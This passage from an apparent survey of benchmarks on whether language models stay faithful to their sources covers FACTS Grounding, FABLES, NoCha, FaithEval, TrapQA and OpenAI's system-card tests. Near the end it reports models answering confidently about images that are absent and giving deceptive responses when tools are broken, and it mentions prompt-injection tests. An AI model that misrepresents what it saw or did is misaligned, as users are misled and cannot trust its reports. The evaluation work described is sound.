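| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% | 41.8% | 49.4% |

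Gemini 3 Pro led the suite by almost seven points but scored five points lower on grounding than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it replaced. The 95% confidence intervals are about two points either way and don't overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop. Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), describes in its text how much Gemini 3 Pro improved on memory and search, but shows the drop in grounding only in the table.

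The drop was larger for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% on grounding, almost 20 points below GPT-5. A developer who moved a document tool to GPT-5.1 because it was newer might have made the tool less faithful to its sources.

It isn't clear why either model got worse. They may have written longer answers. A model that has memorized more facts can also add more of them to its answers, which may help users but fails this test. Cheng and colleagues report only overall scores and call for a finer analysis of what makes questions hard. Gemini 3 Pro also did poorly on Vectara's newer leaderboard, so the weakness is probably not an artefact of Google's judges.

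Self-preference can't explain much of the ranking. With two judges instead of three, a 3.23-point bonus from one judge would raise a model's score by about 1.6 points. GPT-5 was a judge and no Anthropic model was, but GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 7.5 points, far more than such a bonus would add.

The score for OpenAI's o3 also suggests that a judge's error rates depend on which model it is judging. At the measured error rates, the two judges would pass 42% of a model's responses even if none were grounded. But o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, and the correction formula would make both scores negative. The eligibility filter may have removed some of their responses. More likely, the judges detected these models' errors more reliably than those in the test set, perhaps because each faulty response contained several errors.

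OpenAI had taken the lead in grounding by March 25, 2026, when the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, listed GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%. That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score, but the difference is about as large as the margin of error, and the panel included a judge from GPT-5.2's own family. These judges would be expected to give a perfect model 78%, so version 2 may soon have the same trouble separating the best models as version 1 did.

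Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the whole suite on the same day with an average of 67.71%. It scored 78.93% on memory and 85.56% on search, both higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Given that average, its grounding and image scores must total about 106 points, compared with 115 for Gemini 3 Pro, so it did worse on grounding, images or both.

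## FABLES and NoCha: testing comprehension of whole books

A model can write a faithful summary of a long report by rewording the plainest sentence from each chapter, even if it would incorrectly answer a question about how the chapters relate to each other. Evaluators therefore test comprehension separately, with questions that have known answers.

### SQuAD and needles in haystacks

The best-known early test is SQuAD, which Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford published in 2016. It has more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a run of words from the paragraph. By early 2018 the best systems had matched the human score.

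Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already raised doubts in 2017 about how well these systems understood what they read. They gave each paragraph an extra sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. The added sentence mentioned a quarterback called Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across 16 systems, the average F1 score fell from 75% to 36%. The systems had apparently learned to look for a sentence that shared words with the question.

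When models began to accept much longer inputs, developers wanted to know whether the models could use all of the text. In 2023 Greg Kamradt devised the "needle in a haystack" test. He took a long run of unrelated essays, inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. By changing the length of the text and the position of the sentence, an evaluator can find out which parts of a long input the model can retrieve information from. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) points out that some early long-context models failed even this test.

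But the needle repeats most of the question's words and has nothing to do with the text around it, so a model can find it by matching words, much as the SQuAD systems did. *NoLiMa*, a harder version of the test, removes most of the shared wording. The 13 models tested did well on short texts, but their accuracy fell substantially as the texts grew longer. Even this version tests whether a model can find one fact in one place, while questions about a novel or a long contract often require connecting facts from many places.

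### FABLES: readers check the summaries

Only someone who has read a whole book can judge a summary of it. Paying people to read novels for this purpose is expensive. Famous novels are a poor alternative because models have probably seen them in training, along with many summaries of them. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by recruiting 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. They used 26 books, nearly all from 2023 or 2024, with an average length of 121,000 tokens, or more than 90,000 words.

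Five models summarised each book. The researchers cut the text into chunks and had the model summarise each chunk, then merge the summaries. GPT-4 split the merged summaries into 3,158 claims. Someone who had read the book labelled each claim and, where possible, quoted the evidence. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, and the reader was paid $200.

| Model | Tokens per chunk | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
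|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Claude's summaries had about 23 claims each, so on average about two per summary were not fully faithful. Only five of the roughly 130 summaries were faithful in every claim.

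The models differed in how much text they read at once, so the differences in the table may not come from the models alone. Still, reading more at once didn't make the claims more faithful. GPT-4, which read the books a few pages at a time, did as well as GPT-4 Turbo, which could often read a whole novel at once. Reading more may have helped with the order of events, since readers complained about chronology in 46% of GPT-4's summaries and 36% of GPT-4 Turbo's.

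The researchers classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% misdescribed an event. Readers could refute 37% of the claims from an explicit statement in the book. For example, one summary described a brief affair between a woman and a doctor, although the novel says they are married. Refuting half of the claims required indirect reasoning, such as deciding whether a scene shows hostility towards a servant or only protectiveness towards someone else. Refuting another 6% required facts from outside the book. For instance, one summary called *Wildfire* the first novel in its series, but it is the second, which the novel doesn't mention.

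Readers complained about omissions roughly as often as about factual errors. They criticised omissions in 52% of Claude's summaries and factual errors in 58%. For the other models, the ranges were 65% to 85% for omissions and 69% to 85% for factual errors. Depending on the model, between a third and two-thirds of summaries left out key events. Readers made these criticisms in free-form comments and didn't list everything missing, so the true rates of omission are probably higher.

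Some models also mixed the author's biography or the dedications into the plot. Claude did not, but at least 20% of its summaries overemphasized the end of the book.

Newer models still favour endings. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 older novels with summaries by nine models. Another model matched each summary sentence with the chapters it describes. On a scale from 0 (the start of the novel) to 1 (the end), the average position was 0.54 for Wikipedia and 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but GPT 5.4 also showed a visible spike in coverage of the final part of the book. When the models received only the title and author, their average was about 0.53. The emphasis on endings therefore seems to come from how models handle a long text rather than from what they remember about the plot.

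Omissions may have become less of a problem. Hicke and colleagues found that GPT 5.4's summaries skipped 17% of chapters, compared with 22% for those by Wikipedia's editors, although GPT 5.4's were also about a fifth longer. But the study measured which chapters a summary covers, and a sentence can be matched to the right chapter even if it gets the events wrong.

### Models as raters of book summaries

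Human checking cost about $40 per summary, far too much to repeat for every new version of a model, so Kim and colleagues tried using models as raters on seven of the books. They left out partly supported claims and used the remaining 723, of which readers had marked 654 as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. The table shows how many claims each rater flagged, calculated from the published F1 scores.

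| Rater | Evidence supplied | Unfaithful claims caught (of 69) | Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 654) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 55 | 534 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by readers | 57 | 315 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five retrieved passages | 41 | 219 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 28 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 41 | 31 |

GPT-4 Turbo still rejected almost half of the faithful claims when given the readers' own quotations as evidence. A short quotation is often hard to interpret without the rest of the story. When given the whole book, the model rejected far fewer faithful claims but also missed 41 of the 69 unfaithful ones.

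Claude did best but still accepted 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims, a false acceptance rate of 41%. Nearly half of the claims it flagged were faithful. Its F1 score for faithful claims was 95.5, but a rater that accepted everything would have scored 95.0, because nine in ten claims were faithful. The judges in FACTS Grounding had similar trouble with documents of a few pages.

### NoCha: credit only for both claims

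Checking a claim against a novel tests comprehension, and several of the same researchers turned the task into a benchmark. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, had readers write pairs of claims about 67 novels, all but four published in 2023 or 2024. One claim in each pair is true, and the other changes a detail to make it false. The researchers kept most of the pairs private so that developers couldn't train on them.

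The NoCha benchmark's website has an example pair of claims about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and in the false claim she can. The "key" is really a cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify.

The model receives the whole book with one claim, explains its reasoning and answers true or false. It judges the other claim in the pair separately, and gets credit for the pair only if both answers are right. A model that guesses at random gets, on average, 50% of single claims and 25% of pairs right. A model that always answers "true" gets 50% of single claims right but 0% of pairs.

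| Model | True claims judged correctly | False claims judged correctly | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma-10M, simple prompt | 77.5% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

All the open-weight models scored below 25% on pairs, some because they strongly favoured one answer. Gemma-10M, for instance, labelled most claims true.

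GPT-4o's failures also followed a pattern. It attempted 617 pairs and got both claims right in 344. The published totals imply that it got both wrong in only 15 and exactly one right in 258. In those 258 pairs, about 42% of the total, it gave the same verdict on two claims that contradict each other. Its 77% accuracy on single claims does not show this inconsistency.

To estimate human performance, Karpinska and colleagues asked other people who had read the same books to label 152 claims. These readers agreed with the original labels on 148, or 97.4%. This score is for single claims, so it should be compared with GPT-4o's 77% on single claims rather than its 56% on pairs. If people's errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, they would get about 95% of pairs right.

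Models also scored far lower on NoCha than on needle tests. GPT-4 Turbo found a plain needle in 128,000 tokens 100% of the time but scored 40% on NoCha. Command R, an open-weight model, found the needle 98% of the time but scored at most 23% on NoCha.

Even paired scoring gives some credit for faulty reading. In a sample of claims that the models had labelled correctly, Claude 3 Opus's explanations were wrong 17% of the time, GPT-4o's 22% and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 66%. GPT-4o correctly rejected one claim about a murder but supported its answer with a sentence that doesn't appear in the novel. *GRACE* later also found right answers accompanied by faulty reasoning steps.

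### One passage or the whole book

For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book someone would have to read to judge them. The third column in the table pools results from the commercial models, which received the whole book. The last column gives results for GPT-4o when it received only the 50 excerpts that best matched the claim in a keyword search.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
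|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The models did worse when they had to combine evidence from across the book, but the gap is uncertain because only 15 of the pairs depended on one or two sentences. Even those pairs were much harder than a needle test, probably because the evidence was part of the story and didn't stand out.

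The 50 excerpts made up about 17% of a book on average. With them, GPT-4o got 49.7% of all 1,001 pairs right. That is not far below the 55.8% it got with the full text of the books short enough for it to read. So a model can get a fair NoCha score from fragments, and only the pairs that depend on the whole book test whether it followed the whole book.

Extra text can also lower accuracy. For four short-story collections, the researchers compared giving a model only the relevant story with giving it the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on the same claims fell by as much as 44.5 points when it had the whole collection, while the Gemini models were fairly steady. This matters to anyone who uploads a folder of documents to ask about one of them.

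Accuracy also varied with the novel's setting. The commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, where the author invents much of the world. Models may fill gaps with general knowledge, which works only when the book resembles the real world. If so, they could make similar errors about a company's unusual internal rules.

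### Results since 2024

The models in these two studies are long obsolete. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that by February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, led NoCha with 67.4%. This was clearly better than GPT-4o but still far below human performance.

Pham and colleagues also tried to train small models for the task. They had Claude write pairs of claims from chapter outlines of older novels because 83% of the claims it wrote this way were free of errors, compared with 27% when it worked from the full text. After training on such pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 27.9% to 76.0% on new pairs of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha, whose human-written claims often depend on details that an outline leaves out. A developer who tested the model only on Claude's pairs would have greatly overestimated its progress.

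Models soon reached the top of the scale on another fiction test, Fiction.liveBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as 36 questions about 30 stories, each in several lengths. Many questions require the reader to infer what a character knows. OpenAI's o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. A perfect score on so few questions is less conclusive than it looks, because a model that is right 92% of the time would answer all 36 correctly about once in 20 attempts.

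Yet o3 scored only 36.2% on the second version of FACTS Grounding, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from the same judges. Most of the benchmark's documents are only a few pages long, so o3 probably understood them but added information that wasn't in them. Developers therefore can't substitute a comprehension score for a faithfulness score.

Larger tests left more room for improvement. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions about 103 novels using their Wikipedia or Baidu Baike pages, then removed every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book. Of 11,584 questions, 1,124 remained after this and other checks. No model answered more than 11.7% of them without the text. When a book fitted in the model's input, models scored an average of 4.4 points higher with the whole text than when they searched it repeatedly. The best score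 with repeated searching was 64.8%, which GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models exceeded when given the whole text. Du and colleagues found 95 of 100 sampled questions fully correct, so even a perfect reader might score only about 95%.

*LongBench Pro* (2026), a test in English and Chinese, reports scores of 73.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.6 for GPT-5. On its hardest questions, they scored 50.8 and 48.4.

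When developers release a model, they often report results on tests that are closer to the needle-in-a-haystack test than to NoCha. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, includes results on MRCR v2, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists MRCR v2 and GraphWalks as its long-context tests. In MRCR v2, a long conversation contains several almost identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. In GraphWalks, the model has to trace paths through a network whose links are listed in the text.

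Scores on these tests have changed abruptly from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR v2 at one million tokens, while the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. In a comparison reported by the technology site AllThings.How, Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and the next version, Opus 4.7, fell to 32.2%. Opus 4.7's coding scores rose, so a customer who upgraded for coding could have ended up with a worse tool for searching long files.

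According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 79.4 on GraphWalks at one million tokens by June 2026, compared with 68.1 for Opus 4.8. Current models can evidently keep track of many explicit details in a very long text. But many of NoCha's claims depend on something the novel only implies, whereas every link in GraphWalks and every poem in MRCR v2 is written out in full.

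## Tests in which the source is missing or contradicts what the model knows

A model can answer a question about a document correctly without using the document, because it may have learned the answer in training. Evaluators can check for this by altering the source. Suppose an article states that Google began in 1998, and a model gives that year in its answer. If the evaluator deletes the date and the model still answers "1998", the answer comes from training. If the evaluator instead changes the date to 2001 and the model still answers "1998", the model has used the date it learned in training rather than the one in the article.

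If a model still gives the correct date after the date is deleted from the article, its correct answer with the original article is not evidence that it used the article, because it would have given the same answer anyway. The model may still have used the date in the original article, even though it could answer without it.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses a paired test. A model gets each question twice, once with a passage that contains the key evidence and once with a passage that lacks it. Ideally, the passages are otherwise identical. The model should answer when the evidence is present and abstain when it is missing, for instance by replying "I don't know". A model that always answers or always abstains fails every pair.

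The paper sorts responses into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers. When the evidence is missing, a correct answer may come from the model's memory, while a wrong one is usually made up. The difference would matter to a user, but a test that counts only abstentions treats both as the same failure.

### How FaithEval alters its sources

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) altered sources in three ways and tested 18 models on about 4,900 questions. The table shows an example of each alteration.

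| Kind of source | What the source contains | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (2,400 items) | The shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took public transport in 2015 | Which group was larger in 2009? | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent (1,500 items) | Two documents that give the tiger in *Life of Pi* different names | What is the tiger's name? | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual (1,000 items) | An article claiming that wood is magnetic, with supposed evidence from early Scandinavian shipbuilders | Why does a tree branch float on water? | Wood is magnetic |

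The unanswerable and inconsistent items come from ten older question sets, including SQuAD. For an unanswerable item, GPT-4o rewrote the passage so that it no longer supported the answer, adding sentences where needed to keep it coherent. For an inconsistent item, GPT-4o invented a second answer and rewrote the passage to support it. The researchers then put the rewritten passage next to the original.

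The counterfactual items come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The researchers picked one of the wrong options at random, and GPT-4o wrote an article of several paragraphs to support it.

A second model, GPT-4o mini, checked that each new passage supported the intended answer and no other. Three crowd workers then judged every unanswerable and inconsistent item, and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. On the unanswerable items, the workers agreed more than 98% of the time.

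The counterfactual articles got a lighter check from a program that looked for the words of the intended answer. Only 68.9% of the articles passed one version of this check, but models showed the same drop in accuracy on just the articles that passed. People who used the articles to answer a sample of the counterfactual questions got 95% right, so most of the items seem sound.

Every prompt included an instruction to give the exact answer "using only the information provided in the context". Prompts for the unanswerable items added that the answer should be "unknown" if the information was missing, and prompts for the inconsistent items added that it should be "conflict" if the documents contradicted each other. The prompts therefore included a warning about what might be wrong with the source, which a user with a faulty document would rarely give.

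A program marked a response correct if it contained the expected word. Some responses failed because of their format. When the researchers also accepted phrases such as "no information", or even just the word "not", the score of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium on unanswerable items rose from 7.4% to 25.3%. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by less than one percentage point.

### Scores and model size

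All the models in the table are now out of date. For the counterfactual items, the table gives each model's rank among the 18, next to its rank on the same science questions asked without an article.

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Rank, counterfactual | Rank, no article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.8% | 85.5% | 18 | 2 |
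| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.9% | 56.3% | 15 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | 37.2% | 6 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 54.6% | 24.9% | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.3% | 27.1% | 14 | 10 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 7.4% | 4.0% | 9 | 6 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 6.3% | 2.6% | 1 | 8 |

Accuracy on ordinary question answering was a poor guide to how models handled missing evidence. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when given the original passages, close to the best score of 80.1%, but abstained only 7.4% of the time when the evidence was removed.

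Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the original passages and also abstained most often. Even so, its two scores imply that it handled both versions of a question correctly between 42% and 62% of the time.

Phi-3-mini followed counterfactual articles better than any other model, but it almost never detected a gap or a conflict. A model that repeats whatever answer a passage seems to offer would produce this pattern.

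Spotting a conflict between the two passages was also harder than answering from either one. Cohere's Command R answered 81% of the questions correctly from the original passage and 88% from the rewritten one, but it reported the conflict only 44% of the time when given both. The paired passages are nearly identical apart from the answer, whereas real sources that disagree usually also differ in date, wording and detail. The scores may therefore not apply to a search tool that retrieves real sources.

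Larger models usually did better on the unanswerable items. Llama-3.1-70B scored 10 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version, and Gemma-2-27B scored 4 points higher than Gemma-2-9B. On the inconsistent items, the larger Llama models did much better than the smaller ones, but the larger Gemma did slightly worse than the smaller one.

On the counterfactual items, larger models more often did worse than smaller ones. Llama-3.1-70B ranked nine places below the 8B version, and Phi-3-medium ranked eight places below Phi-3-mini. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between knowing the science and following the false article was about −0.44. That is only suggestive with so few models, but it makes sense, because a model that doesn't know why wood floats has no knowledge that conflicts with the article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked near the top on both, which is evidence that a model can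 know the science and still answer from the article.

Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step improved their scores when sources lacked the answer or were inconsistent, but the best model still scored only 71.8% when the answer was missing.

Warnings about faulty sources also lowered accuracy on ordinary passages that contained no conflicts. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to such passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. A developer who puts such a warning in every prompt can expect the model to report some conflicts that don't exist.

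### Whether a model should follow a false document

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of FaithEval's science questions correctly without an article, but when given a misleading article, it gave the article's answer only 47.5% of the time. FaithEval counts all other answers as failures. But if an article says that branches float because of magnetism, a pupil who asks why they float is better off being told about buoyancy.

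*HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests that includes FaithEval, notes that developers prioritize accuracy about the world, which makes FaithEval's counterfactual items especially demanding. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) instead aims for "situated faithfulness", in which a model's trust in an outside text depends on the situation.

FaithEval instructs the model to use only the article, so the model should pick "magnetic". The statement would also pass Rashkin and colleagues' "According to the source" test. Many real requests likewise ask only what a source says. A lawyer who asks what a witness statement alleges needs the allegation, whether or not it's true.

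This ability is also useful in practice. A document may contradict a model's memory only because the document is newer, and a model that habitually overrides false documents will sometimes override these correct ones too.

The instruction settles what the model should report, but the most useful reply would often give the article's explanation and add that it is wrong. FaithEval doesn't allow this because it asks for the exact answer. An evaluator could instead ask each question twice, once for the article's explanation and once for the true one. The model should answer "magnetic" and then "buoyant". If it gives the same answer both times, it has failed one of the two tasks.

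Nobody is likely to object to a model that says when information is missing or sources conflict. *Thomson* uses only the two parts of FaithEval that test for this, 3,900 items in all, and links them to legal work, where case materials may be incomplete and retrieved documents may contradict each other.

### Expectations that override the prompt

A model can also neglect true information it has just read. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with questions in which a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there.

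Their test set, TrapQA, has two parts. The first has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that fits both scientists until a final fact rules one out. For example, a prompt might describe a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offer Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. The correct answer is Fermi, although Einstein is more strongly associated with relativity.

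Eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families, chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately. Models often answered those questions correctly and still chose the wrong scientist, so missing knowledge can't explain all the errors.

The second part has 500 everyday choices like the car wash. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. A GPT model wrote the scenarios, which may have made them easier or harder for GPT than for the other models.

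Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often a model met each pattern in training. In simplified form, their result is:

P(shortcut answer) ÷ P(correct answer) ≳ (frequency of shortcut pattern ÷ frequency of correct pattern) × (confidence in shortcut answer ÷ confidence in correct answer)

Suppose "short distance, so walk" appears 20 times as often in a model's training data as "car wash, so bring the car", and the model assigns the same probability to each answer given its pattern. The model will then be about 20 times as likely to recommend walking as bringing the car.

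The derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two patterns, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact. The formula therefore describes what happens when a model fails to use the prompt but can't predict when that will happen, so the test results are better evidence.

TrapQA supplies no document beyond the prompt, so its error rates don't transfer directly to summaries or search answers. But they do make it less plausible that models depart from a text only when they have good reason to doubt it, which could have excused their counterfactual scores on FaithEval.

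### Making words from the source more likely

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make a model rely more on its source without retraining. Before a model picks each token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method adds a bonus, δ, to the logit of every token that appears in the source. This multiplies the token's odds relative to any token outside the source by e^δ, or about 2.7 when δ is 1.

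Suppose a source names Paris as an Olympic host, but the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 60%, "Paris" 30% and all other answers 10%. If "Paris" is the only one of these answers that appears in the source, adding a bonus of 1 to its logit raises its probability to 54% and lowers that of "Tokyo" to 40%.

A second version of the method sets the bonus separately for each request:

δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D

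D measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the source is removed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the greatest possible change). The method uses this deletion test to set how strongly it intervenes. A third version gives a larger share of the bonus to the source tokens that seem most relevant at that point in the answer.

The table compares the second version with the best of three other methods that adjust probabilities as the model writes. The summary score, FactKB, is an automatic measure of factual consistency, and the other figures show accuracy.

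| Task | Model | Best rival | Context-Fidelity Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries | Mistral-7B | 39.2 | 56.0 |
| XSum summaries | Llama-2-13B | 38.8 | 55.0 |
| Questions where source and memory agree | Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 56.5% |
| Questions where source and memory agree | Llama-2-13B | 47.9% | 56.0% |
| Questions where source and memory conflict | Mistral-7B | 73.8% | 36.0% |
| Questions where source and memory conflict | Llama-2-13B | 74.2% | 26.0% |

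On XSum, the method scored 16 or 17 points higher than the best alternative, and 15 points higher with the newer Llama-3-8B. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where scores were already above 94, the gain was at most about three points.

The method did far worse than the best competing method, ADACAD, when the source contradicted the model's memory, which is where a user would most want help. One likely reason is that it favours every word in the source, including irrelevant ones. ADACAD compares the model's predictions with and without the source, and gives more weight to the words that the source makes more likely.

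These results compare the method with similar methods rather than with ordinary generation, so they don't establish how much a developer would gain by using it. Favouring the source's words may also encourage copying, as rewards for faithfulness did in training.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A model can't know what a chart shows without seeing it, so it should reply that there is no image. Any description of the chart is unsupported, and nobody can defend it as a correction of a false source.

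According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), o3 gave confident answers about the nonexistent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The system card reports this under "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. It has three similar tests:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without images, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
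| Browsing with broken tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, recall (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

AbstentionBench contains questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. Recall here is the share of such questions on which the model abstains.

The large improvement on missing images should be interpreted with some care, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on very similar situations. It removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. One of its examples of such a request is a question about a missing image.

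On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, the gain was only nine points, and GPT-5 still failed to abstain on 47% of them. GPT-5 may therefore have learned to recognise missing images and broken tools better than missing information in general.

In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. In the revision, OpenAI also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to the missing-image result.

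The 9% figure covers only questions without images. A model could score a perfect 0% by always replying that it can't see an image, so a complete test would also count how often it says this when the image is there. GPT-5 can't be making that second error very often, since it scored 84.2% on MMMU, a test that includes images. A developer who trains a model to report missing inputs should still measure both errors.

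The figure also applies only to GPT-5's reasoning model. ChatGPT at the time sent most questions to a faster model, for which the card gives no missing-image result. Few people ask about an image they forgot to attach, so the 86.7% figure does not estimate how often o3 misled users. OpenAI put o3's rate of deception at 4.8% on conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic.

The GPT-5 card's tests of misleading sources use prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a web page, an email or a tool's output. A model passes if it ignores the instructions. A model that always passes could still repeat a false claim from the same page, so these tests can't replace FaithEval's counterfactual items.

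Evaluators also need to measure results like the missing-image rate again when the model changes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for an October 2025 update, covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, image input and hallucinations, but has no section on missing images. Its hallucination test, SimpleQA, measures factuality using short questions with no source supplied. The hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, but a customer couldn't tell from this whether the updated model was still as likely to report that an image was missing.

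OpenAI still documents some releases this way. By late November 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, and an October update to GPT-6 Luna as an addendum to Luna's. A customer who relies on a model to notice a missing attachment should check that the document for the exact version includes a test for this. If it doesn't, the customer can easily run one by sending the model a few dozen ordinary requests, both with and without their attachments, in mixed order.

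## OpenAI's forecasts of error rates before release

The benchmarks described so far use requests written or selected for a test. OpenAI has also tested models on its users' own conversations. In one study, it forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then counted how often it did after release. That study is the most direct evidence on whether a score from before release predicts how often a model misbehaves afterwards, although few of the behaviours it tracks concern how a model represents its sources.

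### Factual errors on ChatGPT prompts

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates on prompts meant to represent real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A judge model with web access extracted factual claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI reported three figures for two versions of GPT-5 and the models they replaced, o3 and GPT-4o.

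| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, faster version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Counting correct claims helps show whether a model makes fewer errors by saying less. The faster GPT-5 did this to some extent. Its error rate per claim was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but it made about 16% fewer claims per response. Making fewer claims therefore probably accounts for part of the 44% fall in responses with a major error.

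All three figures measure factuality, because the judge checked claims against the web at large and not specifically against the pages the model had opened. People who checked the claims the judge had extracted agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find real errors people had missed. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the 4.5% error rate being measured, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute figures.

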